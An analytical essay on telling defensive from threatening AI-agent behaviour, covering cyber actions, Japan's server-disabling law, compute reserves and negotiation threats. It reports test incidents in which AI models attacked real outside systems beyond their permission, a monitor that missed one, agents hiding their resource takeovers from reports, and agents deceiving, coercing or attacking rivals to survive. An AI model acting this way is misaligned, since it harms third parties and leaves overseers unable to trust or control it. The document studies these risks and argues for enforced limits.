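| **Run decoys** | Nothing, unless it enters one | Detecting intruders | Infecting anyone who opens a planted file | Let decoys record visits but not send code |
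| **Scan outside systems** | Probes of its machines | Looking for flaws to report | Choosing a target | Scan only with the other owner's consent |
| **Trace intruders** | Requests for records, or a break-in | Finding the source of an attack | Spying or preparing sabotage | Use one's own records and ask for other people's |
| **Disable an intruder's servers** | A break-in, then missing files or changed settings | Stopping an attack | Sabotage | Remove the permission and ask the server's administrator to act |

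Patching, filtering, isolation, new passwords and decoys work inside the owner's network, so outsiders have little to fear from them if the restrictions hold. The owner could still be hardening its network against retaliation before it attacks. Jervis counted shields for cities as offensive for this reason. The comparison is weaker for computer networks because other owners can usually harden theirs in reply, and few companies rely on the threat of mutual ruin to deter attacks.

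Filters need an especially precise definition, because a filter that can only discard traffic is much harder to turn into a weapon. The NSA's defensive system could block hostile traffic, slow it down or make an intruder think that an attack had succeeded. But the agency could also use what it learned about attackers to redirect internet traffic or deliver malicious code to a target, using software it had placed on servers around the world. In his reply to the reviewers, Buchanan says that China turned its national internet filter, the Great Firewall, into a "Great Cannon" in 2015 and attacked GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

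Scanning means sending messages to a machine to learn which services it runs and whether they have weaknesses. Defenders do this, but *A Survey on Agentic Security* lists scanning as a stage of an attack. A neighbour can learn very little from a single probe because probes are so common. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, in *On the Cyber Response Strengthening Act and Its Companion Act* (2025), reports that each monitored internet address faced an attempted attack about every 13 seconds in 2024.

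In one of the test incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and then broke into one company. The other targets would probably have struggled to tell the scans from a researcher's survey. Whoever runs a scan could remove this doubt by asking for consent first. They could instead scan from a published address with contact details, but this is weaker evidence of good intent because an attacker could do the same.

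An owner can trace an intruder by studying its own logs and asking other administrators for theirs, or by breaking into each machine along the trail, as the NSA did. Breaking in is likely to harm bystanders. According to the National Cybersecurity Office, attackers hide behind several layers of hijacked machines, so the first machine on the trail probably belongs to another victim, who would then have a second intruder.

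### Japan's law on disabling servers

Disabling a server is the hardest action to show to be defensive, because it usually requires a break-in. Governments nevertheless authorise it as part of what they call active cyber defence. The National Cybersecurity Office cites a 2024 American operation against hijacked routers linked to the hacking group Volt Typhoon and Canadian action against attackers' foreign servers since 2019, and says that Britain and Australia have made similar efforts. Japan's parliament passed two laws on active cyber defence in May 2025. Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) reports that the cabinet chose to start operations on 1 October 2026.

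The Cabinet Secretariat's text of the companion bill adds the new powers to the law on police duties. A specially designated officer may act on signs of a cyberattack if there is an urgent need to prevent serious harm to people or property. The officer can order the administrator of a computer involved in the attack to delete the malicious files, or can connect to the computer and delete them directly.

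An independent commission must approve the action in advance. If there is no time, the officer can act first but must inform the commission promptly afterwards. When the computer may be abroad, only officers of the National Police Agency can act, and they must first consult the foreign minister. The *Guidelines on the Operation of Access and Neutralisation Measures* (2025) of Japan's National Security Council also require the council to discuss an overall policy before any action against servers abroad, and ministers to report to it afterwards.

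The National Cybersecurity Office describes three technical steps. Officers log in to a server remotely, for example by exploiting a weakness in it. They check which programs the server holds and which are running. Then they stop or delete the attack program, or change the settings to keep the attacker out. During the first two steps, an administrator watching the server could not tell the officers from ordinary intruders.

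The office accepts that such an action may violate another country's sovereignty. In that case, Japan would rely on doctrines such as *necessity* in international law, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Japan Press Weekly, an outlet aligned with the Japanese Communist Party, argues that disabling a foreign server could count as a pre-emptive act of war. Deleting one program falls far short of an armed attack, but a foreign government that found the intrusion might not know that the intruder intended nothing more.

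The military's role makes the distinction harder. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to act with the police against highly organised foreign attacks if the forces' special skills or information are essential. Japan's Defence Ministry, in *Why Do the Self-Defense Forces Carry Out Access and Neutralisation Measures?* (2025), says that these skills include dealing with intense cyberattacks in wartime. A neighbouring country would reasonably expect a unit with such skills to be able to do more than delete malicious files.

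Most of the safeguards restrain Japanese officials but do not reassure the other side at the time, because the approvals happen in Tokyo. The commission must report to parliament how many requests it received and approved, and publish a summary, but this comes later. The most useful signal is the notice that officers must give the server's administrator without delay. A spy or saboteur would normally stay silent, so the notice is some evidence of a defensive aim. However, officers can withhold it if giving it would hinder efforts to prevent harm, or if they cannot locate the administrator.

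Ordering the administrator to delete the files avoids a break-in. But police orders are unlikely to bind administrators abroad, and 99.4% of the attack-related traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses. The law gives these powers only to designated police officers and military units, so a company could not use it to explain why its own agent can disable other people's servers.

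### What "execution authority" measures

Japan's law relies on people to approve the most intrusive actions, and many designers of AI agents do the same. *A Survey on Agentic Security* sorts agents into four levels by how much they can do without approval. Level 0 agents only make recommendations, and Level 1 agents assist a human operator. Level 2 agents carry out parts of a job but need approval at critical points, and Level 3 agents work from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

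The survey counts Levels 1 to 3 as having some authority to execute actions, which includes all 47 offensive systems in the comparison and 30 of the 35 defensive ones (85.7%). This makes the two groups look more alike than they are, because it puts an analyst's assistant in the same class as a fully independent agent. Only 5 of the defensive systems (14.3%) reach Level 3, compared with 39 of the offensive ones (83.0%). The share of defensive systems that keep a human approval step is also 85.7%, but only because the same number of systems (five) are at Level 0 as at Level 3.

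A neighbour should not rely heavily on either comparison. The levels describe how freely an agent acts, not where it acts. An agent that disconnects its owner's laptops without asking could be at Level 3 and threaten nobody. One that breaks into a stranger's server after a person clicks "approve" would be at Level 2. The comparison also leaves out dual-use systems, which are the hardest to judge.

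### Why the boundary needs a barrier

In September 2026, Anthropic published a longer assessment of the test incidents in which its models reached the real internet after being told they were offline. The assessment added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. In all four, the models were asked to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and none of the prompts specified which systems they could attack.

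Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the test network. Anthropic later reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions would have helped.

They would have helped less with Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious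 about how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. In September it put more blame on the models, saying they had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. An enforced boundary is the right response in either case, because it does not depend on the agent's beliefs or caution. Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

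Monitoring an agent is a weaker safeguard than confining it. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. Owners also cannot count on victims to notice an intrusion. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. An outsider can also take over a defensive agent, for example by hiding instructions in text the agent reads.

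### A specification for one defensive agent

Suppose a freight company and a competitor exchange bookings through their own servers. The company wants an agent to protect its network without alarming the competitor. The agent's model can probably write exploits, so the company restricts the agent's permissions in the specification instead of assuming it lacks the skill.

| Rule | Actions | What the competitor would see |
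|---|---|---|
| **Allowed at once** | Install updates on company machines; discard suspicious traffic; disconnect office computers; replace staff passwords; run decoys that only record visits; scan the company's own addresses | At most, some failed connections |
| **Allowed after a manager approves** | Take the booking server offline; replace the keys that the competitor's systems use to log in; send a report of an attack | A notice, a new key or a report |
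| **Forbidden** | Probe or log in to outside machines; alter passing traffic; use other people's credentials; store exploits; change software that the company supplies to others; change the agent's own permissions | No probes or logins from the company's addresses |

The manager's approval is there because taking the booking server offline would also disrupt the competitor's business.

A gateway that the agent cannot control enforces the forbidden list. All the company's outbound traffic passes through it, including traffic from any other agents, and it blocks every connection from the agent's machine to the outside. A separate program downloads updates from named software makers and stores copies inside the network. Reports go out on a fixed form with space for times, addresses and a few log entries, which leaves little room for an exploit. The company keeps the credentials for its partners'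 systems where the agent cannot read them. If the company rents the model instead of running it locally, the gateway also needs to allow a connection to the model's provider.

Suppose someone uses a stolen password to log in to the company's network from one of the competitor's servers. The agent blocks that server's address, disconnects the affected laptop and replaces the password. A manager then approves sending the competitor a report with the login times and the server's address. The competitor sees a few failed connections and then the report. It can compare the times with its own records and discover that someone has hijacked its server. An agent with permission to trace intruders by breaking in might have entered the server too, and the competitor would then have had to work out which of the two intruders was the defender.

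A flat ban on probing makes violations easier to recognise. If the company's agent sometimes scanned other networks for good reasons, a probe from the company's address would be little evidence of wrongdoing. Since the specification forbids all such scans, even one shows that someone has broken the rules or taken over a company machine. The absence of probes is weaker evidence of good behaviour, because a hostile company could attack from rented computers elsewhere. The competitor would also need proof that the gateway's rules were in force and that the company could not secretly loosen them.

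Under these limits, the company cannot learn what the NSA learned from the Chinese operators' computers, such as who the next targets were and which tools the attackers had built. It has to rely on the competitor or the police to investigate the hijacked server. If neither does, the agent can keep blocking that address, but it cannot stop the intruder from trying again through another machine.

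## When does holding resources look like defence, and when like a threat?

An agent can harm others without entering their systems if it holds something they need. The freight company's agent might keep spare computing time so that it can search the company's logs during an attack. If the competitor uses the same supplier, it can no longer buy that time. Savings that carry a company through a bad month would also let it sell at a loss until a poorer rival closes. Access, such as a booked place in a queue, can also protect the holder or keep others out. Data is different because holding a copy takes nothing from anyone else, unless the holder has an exclusive licence.

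### Security beyond the border

Jervis describes a similar problem for states that depend on imports. They need supplies to keep arriving in wartime, so even a state that would prefer to keep its present borders may try to control the sources. He says this partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War.

States also try to control land on their borders as a buffer against attack. This can alarm others with interests there, and the new territory then needs protection too. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that whenever he discussed the defence of India he found another area to guard, and that India's gateways were "getting further and further away from India".

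An owner of AI agents might reserve computing time to protect its main service, buy priority access to protect the reservation, and then sign an exclusive contract with the supplier in case others outbid it. Each step would leave less for other customers, even if the owner meant them no harm.

Jervis notes that the motive for controlling resources would disappear if an authority could guarantee access to them. States have no such authority above them, but agents that share a pool of computers often do, because somebody runs the pool.

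### Chamberlain's question

In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany could not want more arms for defence, because its forces were already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked "what then did she want them for?"

His question amounts to a sufficiency test. An observer estimates the most a holder could plausibly need for protection and treats anything beyond that as a sign of another purpose. The test depends only on quantity, so it suits money and computing time, which have no offensive or defensive form.

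Chamberlain was right about Germany, but Jervis warns that such inferences can be wrong. Another of his examples, the London naval conference of 1930, is harder to judge. Japan wanted 70% of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States insisted on 60%. A Japanese spokesman said the lower ratio would make an American attack possible, so his people would suspect the Americans of wanting to keep that option. But the United States also had the Philippines to protect, and neither country could protect its territories without weakening the other's defences, so the United States could need cruisers that Japan considered surplus.

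Need also depends on how much safety the holder wants. After the First World War, France was willing to give up more than Britain for security, and it kept a larger army. Jervis thinks it is hard to say how much security a state should seek. Seeking too much can start an arms race, and seeking too little can leave a state with too few arms to face an aggressor.

### A pool of 1,000 hours

Suppose ten companies share a pool that supplies 1,000 compute-hours a day (a compute-hour is one hour on one machine). Each company's agent uses 80 hours on a normal day and 120 on its busiest. Nobody can store a compute-hour, so a reserve here means a right to extra hours every day, whether or not the agent uses them. The table shows what happens if one agent takes a reserve and the other nine do not.

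| | No reserve | Reserve of 40 | Reserve of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hours the agent holds** | 80 | 120 | 480 |
| **Hours beyond its busiest day** | None | None | 360 |
| **Hours left for the other nine** | 920 | 880 | 520 |
| **Compared with the 720 they normally use** | 200 spare | 160 spare | 200 short |
| **How many of the nine can have a busy day at once** | 5 | 4 | None |

The 40-hour reserve is just enough for the agent's busiest day, so it passes the sufficiency test. The 400-hour reserve exceeds that need by 360 hours and stops the others from doing even their normal work.

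Even the smaller reserve means that one fewer of the other agents can have a busy day. If all ten agents wanted a reserve of 40 hours, they would need 1,200 hours in total. The first eight could have one, leaving the last two to share 40 hours instead of the 160 they normally use. Every agent therefore has a reason to reserve early, much as each general staff had a reason to hurry in 1914. This is because the pool is fixed. If the supplier could add machines, reserves would raise prices or cause delays instead of leaving some agents short.

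The larger reserve does not prove hostility either. The figure of 120 comes only from the busiest day the others have seen. Suppose the owner expects an intrusion about once in three years, after which its agent would need 480 hours a day to re-examine every record. The owner needs a reserve of 400 if it cannot accept delays on those days, but only 40 if it can. An aggressor could give the same forecast just as easily, though, so, as in the signalling model, it should barely change an observer's mind. Records of past intrusions would be better evidence.

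The test can also miss resources held to exclude someone. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents competed for a limited supply of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. One agent worked out that eight cheap hours would remain, and that it and a potential ally each needed four. It reasoned about the two of them booking one after the other: "This leaves no cheap hours for Agent B." Both bookings would have matched a real need, so an observer looking for a surplus would have found none.

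### Games over a shared resource

In several experiments, agents compete for a shared resource. Most of the experiments are about cooperation, but they also show how little a rival could tell about an agent's motives.

An early example is a game called Gathering. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two simple agents to play it by trial and error. Each agent earned a point for every apple it collected, and apples grew back after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earned no points, so the only reason to fire was to compete for apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce and less often where they were plentiful.

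Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired, but they recognised that it might fire either out of greed, to have all the apples, or out of fear that its rival would fire first. Counting shots cannot distinguish these motives. An agent that only wanted to protect itself could try to dodge, but if it fired, it used the same beam as an aggressor. Researchers still use Gathering with language models. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes the choice in the game as sharing peacefully or attacking to monopolise the apples, which leaves out attacking out of fear.

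*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a harder version. Five agents share an orchard where a picked apple grows back only if other apples still hang nearby. An agent can "zap" a rival, which sends it away and freezes it for 12 steps. Guo and colleagues tested eight models in teams of five copies, in three orchards, with five trials of up to 400 steps in each. Every team stripped its orchard in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 kept apples growing longest, but from the third trial almost all its agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile because others took whatever they left. When one Claude agent played with four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the apples ran out as early as they did with those models' own teams.

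In one of these mixed games, the Claude agent named another agent, E, as the main culprit and noted that "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." The note suggests that Claude was protecting the orchard. But agents could not talk or read each other's notes, so E could see only that a competitor had driven it away from the apples. Restraint was also hard to interpret because apples changed in value as they ripened. An agent that left an apple hanging might have been saving the orchard or waiting for the apple to become more valuable.

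Even when an agent is clearly taking resources to survive, it can still be a threat to others. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no new supply. Each step used up energy, and an agent with none left died. An agent could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while two Claude models never did. One attacker apologised and explained, correctly, that it needed the energy to survive. The percentages are consistent with only six trials per model, and GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game, so the results are weak evidence of how often newer models would attack.

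A larger reserve would have made both of those agents less dangerous to each other, at least for a time. Jervis makes a similar point about the stag hunt, where a hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) offers weak support from simulated trade. Agents whose stock was in the lowest quarter had 1.58 times the odds of sending misaligned messages. When other AI models judged the messages, the ratio fell to between 1.10 and 1.36 and was no longer statistically significant. If the effect is real, banning reserves entirely could make agents behave worse towards each other.

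*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the problem of reserves. An agent had filled a shared job queue with just enough work to finish by its deadline when a second agent arrived and could not run anything. The experiment measured whether the first agent would pause or cancel jobs. Of the five models tested, Grok 4.3 gave way most often, at a rate 17 percentage points above that of the least generous model. The second agent could not easily have told whether the first needed the whole queue or wanted to keep others out.

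The agent holding the queue also had reason to be wary, because some newcomers tried to deceive it when it refused. One Gemini agent posed as the system, said the simulation had ended, and told a Kimi agent to run a command that would have cancelled all its jobs. The agents that received such messages generally recognised the trick.

### Reserves that threaten less

Whoever runs a shared pool can set rules that keep most of the insurance while limiting the harm to others. The table compares four such rules for the ten companies. The comparison is an inference from the evidence in this section, since no experiment has tested the four against each other.

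| Rule | What the holder keeps | What the rule prevents | Cost to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reservations expire** | Certain hours for a day or a week | Permanent control of part of the pool | It may fail to renew when the pool is busiest |
| **Nobody can resell hours or keep them idle** | First call on its reserved hours | Profiting from a shortage, or causing one with unused hours | It cannot recover the price of hours it does not need, and must wait while other jobs stop |
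| **Caps follow measured use** | Normal use plus a margin, such as 120 hours | Holdings of 480 hours | It has no cover for an emergency larger than any before |
| **All agents share one reserve** | A claim on 200 common hours | The rush to build private reserves | Others may have drained the reserve when it needs help |

Reservations that expire work much like the series of small bargains that Jervis recommends, in which each side can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if it has not. If an agent reserves 400 hours for one day and uses only 90, the operator can refuse its next request. A reservation that renewed automatically would not have this advantage.

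The ban on idle hours does the most to reduce the harm from an innocent reserve. On a normal day, the operator lends the 40 spare hours to other agents, on condition that their jobs stop when the holder needs the hours back. The other agents then lose no hours to the reserve until a busy day. However, an aggressor with a reserve of 400 hours could call them back at the worst moment for a rival and fill them with pointless work, so this rule needs a cap as well.

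*RSI Arena* (2026) describes a working system in which ten AI agents ran experiments on a cluster of 64 GPUs, and each could hold at most 16 at a time. Agents waited in queues and could lose interruptible jobs, and the platform charged every GPU-hour to their budgets. A public livestream showed each agent's actions and remaining budget, so outsiders could watch for hoarding. However, the cap would not stop a coalition of four agents from filling the cluster by holding 16 GPUs each.

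That cap was the same for everyone. A cap tied to past use is fairer to agents with different needs, but past use is a poor measure of need. *ComputeWise* (2026) found that eight models put only 52% of their GPU time into work that the answer required. At that rate, an agent that uses 80 hours needs about 42. An agent could also raise its future cap by wasting hours now. Charging for GPU hours discourages this because they can be expensive. In one run, the GPU time an agent held would have cost about $520 at cloud prices, and the model's own text about $2.

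A shared reserve uses the pool most efficiently. The ten agents normally use 800 hours, which leaves 200, enough for five of them to have a busy day at once. If each agent has a busy day one day in ten, independently of the others, more than five will be busy on the same day only about once in 6,800 days. Fully covering every agent with a private reserve would take 400 hours. But if one attack hits all ten companies at once, the agents will need 400 extra hours, and the shared reserve has only 200.

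The agents also have to leave the reserve alone when they don't need it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents private batteries and a shared, self-replenishing energy reserve, and told each to keep its own electricity service running. GPT, Gemini and Grok models preserved the reserve when demand didn't exceed its maximum replenishment rate. When demand was 1.2 times that rate, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, and within five to seven rounds it fell below the level at which it replenished fastest. Calculations showed that even self-interested agents could have sustained the reserve by giving enough weight to their own later needs.

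None of those agents had been told to harm the others, and none could see what the others had taken. An agent that found the reserve empty could not have told whether the others had emptied it to protect themselves or to do harm. Publishing every withdrawal would at least show which agents took more than they used.

Equal power among the agents may help too. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four equal agents kept a shared pool of money near its capacity over 12 rounds, while pools collapsed earlier and more often when some agents had more power. Letting one agent decide who may draw on the reserve would also be unwise, because it may favour agents labelled as its own model. In a purchasing scenario, Cassel and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave resources 51% of the time to a GPT-5.5 agent labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to a real Opus agent labelled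 as GPT-5.5.

Something outside the agents needs to enforce all four rules. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li et al., 2026) gave agents tasks that needed something another running task already held, such as a file lock, disk space or a meeting room. Across 268 cases and 17 models, agents finished their own task and made the existing one fail in 44.5% of runs. The rate was 54.5% when the existing task held a lock or lease, so a reservation does little to protect a task from an agent that is technically able to cancel it. Instructing agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered the overall rate only to 38.2%.

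These agents took over resources because something was blocking their task, not to hoard them or protect themselves. The owner of a task they broke would see only that it had failed. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done. The researchers recommend quotas, isolation between tasks and explicit rules for handing resources over.

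An operator can enforce such rules only inside its own pool. An owner that stays within its cap there can still rent machines elsewhere, and nobody limits its cash.

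## Which negotiating powers protect an agent without threatening the other side?

Cash helps in a negotiation too, because an agent whose owner can afford to wait does not have to accept a bad offer. But the owner could also spend the cash on a campaign to ruin the other party if it refuses a deal. Either use may win better terms, but only the campaign threatens the other party.

Suppose the freight company's agent, A, is negotiating with the competitor's agent, B, over a plan to share delivery routes. A can limit its losses by walking away, keeping its *reserve price* (the worst terms it would accept) private, checking B's claims about its costs, or finding a better deal elsewhere. A could also put pressure on B by sabotaging its booking system, leaking its customer list or punishing it for each refusal, but these powers work only by imposing a loss on B.

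### How different powers lead to the same split

Each side's *disagreement point* is what it gets if they reach no deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two rational negotiators would divide the gains from a deal, given those two points. Let *S* be the total value of the deal, which the two sides can split however they like, and let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be their disagreement points. If A receives *x*, Nash's solution is the *x* that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing:

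$$(x-d_A)(S-x-d_B)$$

The two gains always add up to $S-d_A-d_B$, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each side therefore gets its disagreement point plus half of what is left, which makes A's share

$$d_A+\frac{S-d_A-d_B}{2}=\frac{S+d_A-d_B}{2}$$

Suppose sharing routes is worth 100 in total, and each company could get 20 without the other. The table shows what happens if A finds a better alternative for itself or destroys B's.

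| | At the start | A raises its own alternative to 40 | A cuts B's alternative to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's share of the deal** | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| **B's share of the deal** | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| **What A gets without a deal** | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| **What B gets without a deal** | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The contract is the same in the last two columns, so nobody could tell from the agreed split which power A had used. The difference appears only if the talks fail. B then keeps 20 if A has a better alternative of its own, but nothing if A has destroyed B's alternative. B's eagerness to sign is also misleading, because B gains 20 by agreeing in the first case and 40 in the second, so the deal looks more valuable to B after A has coerced it.

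Sabotage usually harms the saboteur too. If it would harm A by an amount *c* and B by an amount *h*, the formula raises A's share by (*h* − *c*)/2. By this rule, A gains from a threat only if carrying it out would harm B more than it would harm A.

### Threats and warnings

In *Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a statement that the speaker will do something they would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. If the speaker would have a reason to do it anyway, Schelling suggests calling the statement a "warning". A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, but one who says he will shoot is making a threat. A warning gives the other side true information and can spare both sides an outcome that neither wants. A threat works only if the speaker seems bound to carry it out.

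In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling denies that a threat has to hurt its target more than its maker. His example is a driver who threatens to smash another's old car with his own new one, which may work if the other driver believes it. This doesn't contradict Nash's formula, because the two describe different games. Nash's threatener demands only that the two sides agree on something, and any agreement cancels the threat, whereas Schelling's insists on one particular outcome. If A could bind itself irrevocably to refuse anything below 79, B would do better to accept 21 than to leave with 20. An agent that can make such commitments could therefore take much more than the formula predicts.

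However, Schelling's distinction between warnings and threats does not separate protective powers from coercive ones. Suppose A has another offer worth 40. Saying it will leave unless it gets at least 40 is a warning, but saying it will leave unless it gets 60 is a threat, because A would rather accept 50 than leave. If A carried out the threat, B would still have its own alternative of 20. Now suppose A could sell B's customer list at a profit. "Pay me or I will sell it" is a warning, since A has a reason to sell anyway, but the sale would harm B.

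A better test is whether using the power would leave the other side worse off than if the two had never met.

| | A would want to do it anyway (warning) | A would rather not do it (threat) |
|---|---|---|
| **B is no worse off than if they had never met** | Leaving for a better offer | Refusing a profitable deal to get a larger share |
| **B is worse off than if they had never met** | Selling B's secrets | Paying to sabotage B's systems |

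Keeping its reserve price private protects agent A without threatening the other side, B, because the most B can lose is the deal. Checking B's claims doesn't threaten B if A asks for documents, but it does if A breaks into B's files. Having a better alternative to the deal doesn't threaten B unless A obtained it at B's expense, for example by signing an exclusive contract with the only other company B could have worked with.

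The test works less well once the two sides depend on each other. If B has closed its own depot because it relies on A's, A can do serious damage just by ending the deal. The fair comparison is then with a deal that ended with enough notice for B to reopen its depot. Reports of misconduct are also hard to classify. A company that reports a real crime is doing nothing wrong, but an agent that offers to keep quiet in return for a better price is using the report as a threat.

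### The cost of keeping secrets

A private reserve price is harmless by this test, but it can still prevent deals that would benefit both sides. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, explains that a negotiator who is unsure of the other side's position has to weigh asking for more against the risk of being refused.

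Suppose A thinks B's alternative is worth 20 with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.2, and A can make only one offer. If A asks for 60, B will always accept. If A asks for 80, B will accept only when its alternative is 20, so A can expect 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68. A's best choice is therefore to ask for 80, even though one negotiation in five will fail and waste a surplus of 40.

Hammond and colleagues count such failures as conflict because both sides could have done better. They add that more capable agents will not necessarily avoid these failures, which come from the agents' incentives and not from a lack of skill.

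B could try to prevent the failure by saying that its alternative is worth 40, but A has no reason to believe this, because B would gain by saying so even if it were false. Schelling notes that a tax return is useful evidence of a negotiator's finances partly because the law punishes fraud. AI agents may eventually have other ways to prove facts about themselves. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that agents can reach efficient deals if they can reveal private information on condition that it will not be used to make them worse off. This would let an agent keep the protection of secrecy while avoiding some of the failed deals that secrecy causes.

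### An experiment with a coercive option

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to giving a negotiating agent both kinds of power. Two agents had to agree on a meeting time for their users. Either could refuse a slot, and if they never agreed on one, no meeting took place. The influencing agent scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an undesirable slot or no meeting.

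In the coercion version, the influencing agent also had two tools that the other agent lacked. One added a review that managers could see and nobody could withdraw to the professional record of the other agent's user. The second tool reported the other agent for misconduct, which could lead to its suspension. Both tools fail the test above because neither the user nor the agent would have faced these penalties without the negotiation. Six models played the influencing agent against three others and were instructed to negotiate fairly, persuade, deceive or coerce.

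| Instruction | Runs | Won preferred slot | No deal | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Negotiate fairly** | 1,981 | 2.7% | 0% | 0.511 |
| **Persuade** | 2,064 | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.506 |
| **Deceive** | 2,141 | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.782 |
| **Coerce** | 2,359 | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.544 |

Agents that used coercion got their preferred slot in more than half of the runs, but so many negotiations broke down that their average score hardly rose. The result depended heavily on the other agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up the preferred slot in 13% of the coercion runs, and 83% of its runs ended without a deal. GPT-5.4 mini gave up the slot in 73% of its runs, and Gemma 4 in 79%.

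These figures do not isolate the effect of the coercive tools. The instructions forbade the coercing agent to make concessions, which could explain many of the wins. A configuration mistake also ended its negotiations after 8 turns instead of 12. All the failures in this version were runs that reached the limit, so some might have ended in a deal with more time. Runs in which the agent used a coercive technique scored below the fair-negotiation average, and escalating threats were associated with a score 0.40 lower. These results give no sign that threats helped, but they do not prove that threats backfired, because agents may escalate mainly when they meet resistance.

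Deception worked much better than coercion. This suggests that being able to check claims, such as whether the other user is really busy on Tuesday, would have protected the target more than any ability to punish. Walking away offered little protection here, because no meeting scored as badly as the worst slot.

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) takes a cruder approach to threats in a simulation of a shared resource. The researchers prompt one agent to take 25 units every month, threaten to use up the whole resource if anyone objects, and never negotiate. In both experiments the researchers chose the coercive strategy, so neither shows whether an agent would choose it on its own.

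A simple experiment could test whether an agent prefers to strengthen its own position or weaken the other side's. Before negotiating, the agent could pay the same price either to raise what it would get without a deal by 20 or to cut what the other side would get by 20. Nash's formula gives the agent the same share either way. An agent that consistently chose the cut would be showing a preference for harming the other side, which its negotiated results could not reveal.

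### Commitments that protect against threats

Hammond and colleagues describe the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use. An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise is easier to trust, but it can use the same ability to extort others by binding itself to carry out a threat. Binding promises can also help extortionists. For example, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the attacker can guarantee to restore them. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to make threats, such as releasing a person's private information or hacking another agent to limit its resources.

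Commitments can also defend against threats. Schelling gives the examples of bank vaults with time locks and lorries with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm. A robber gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot comply. An owner could deny its agent permission to make unplanned payments or to accept terms below a fixed limit. This harms nobody who is negotiating honestly, although a rigid limit will sometimes prevent a good deal. The other side has to know about the limit before it commits to a threat, because otherwise it may carry out the threat and leave both sides worse off.

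A *surrogate goal* is a less obvious defence. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking a rival. The rival can instruct its agent to care as much about preventing the company from burning 100 dollars as about preventing the advertisements. The company can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to itself. But if the threat fails and the company carries it out, the rival suffers no harm.

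In the Nash example, B's agent would bargain as though its alternative had fallen to 0, so A would still get 60 and B's share would not improve. But if the talks failed, B's owner would keep its 20. The surrogate goal thus removes the damage from a failed negotiation without weakening A.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal in 101 threat scenarios. Simply describing the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Further training did much better at making models respond to the harmless threat as they would to the real one, and so did using separate prompts to detect a harmless threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and decide how to respond. The separate prompts had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. For the defence to work, the threatener has to believe that the agent has the goal. It also has to choose the harmless threat, and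 it has no reason to prefer that one if the agent treats both alike.

### When retaliation is defensive

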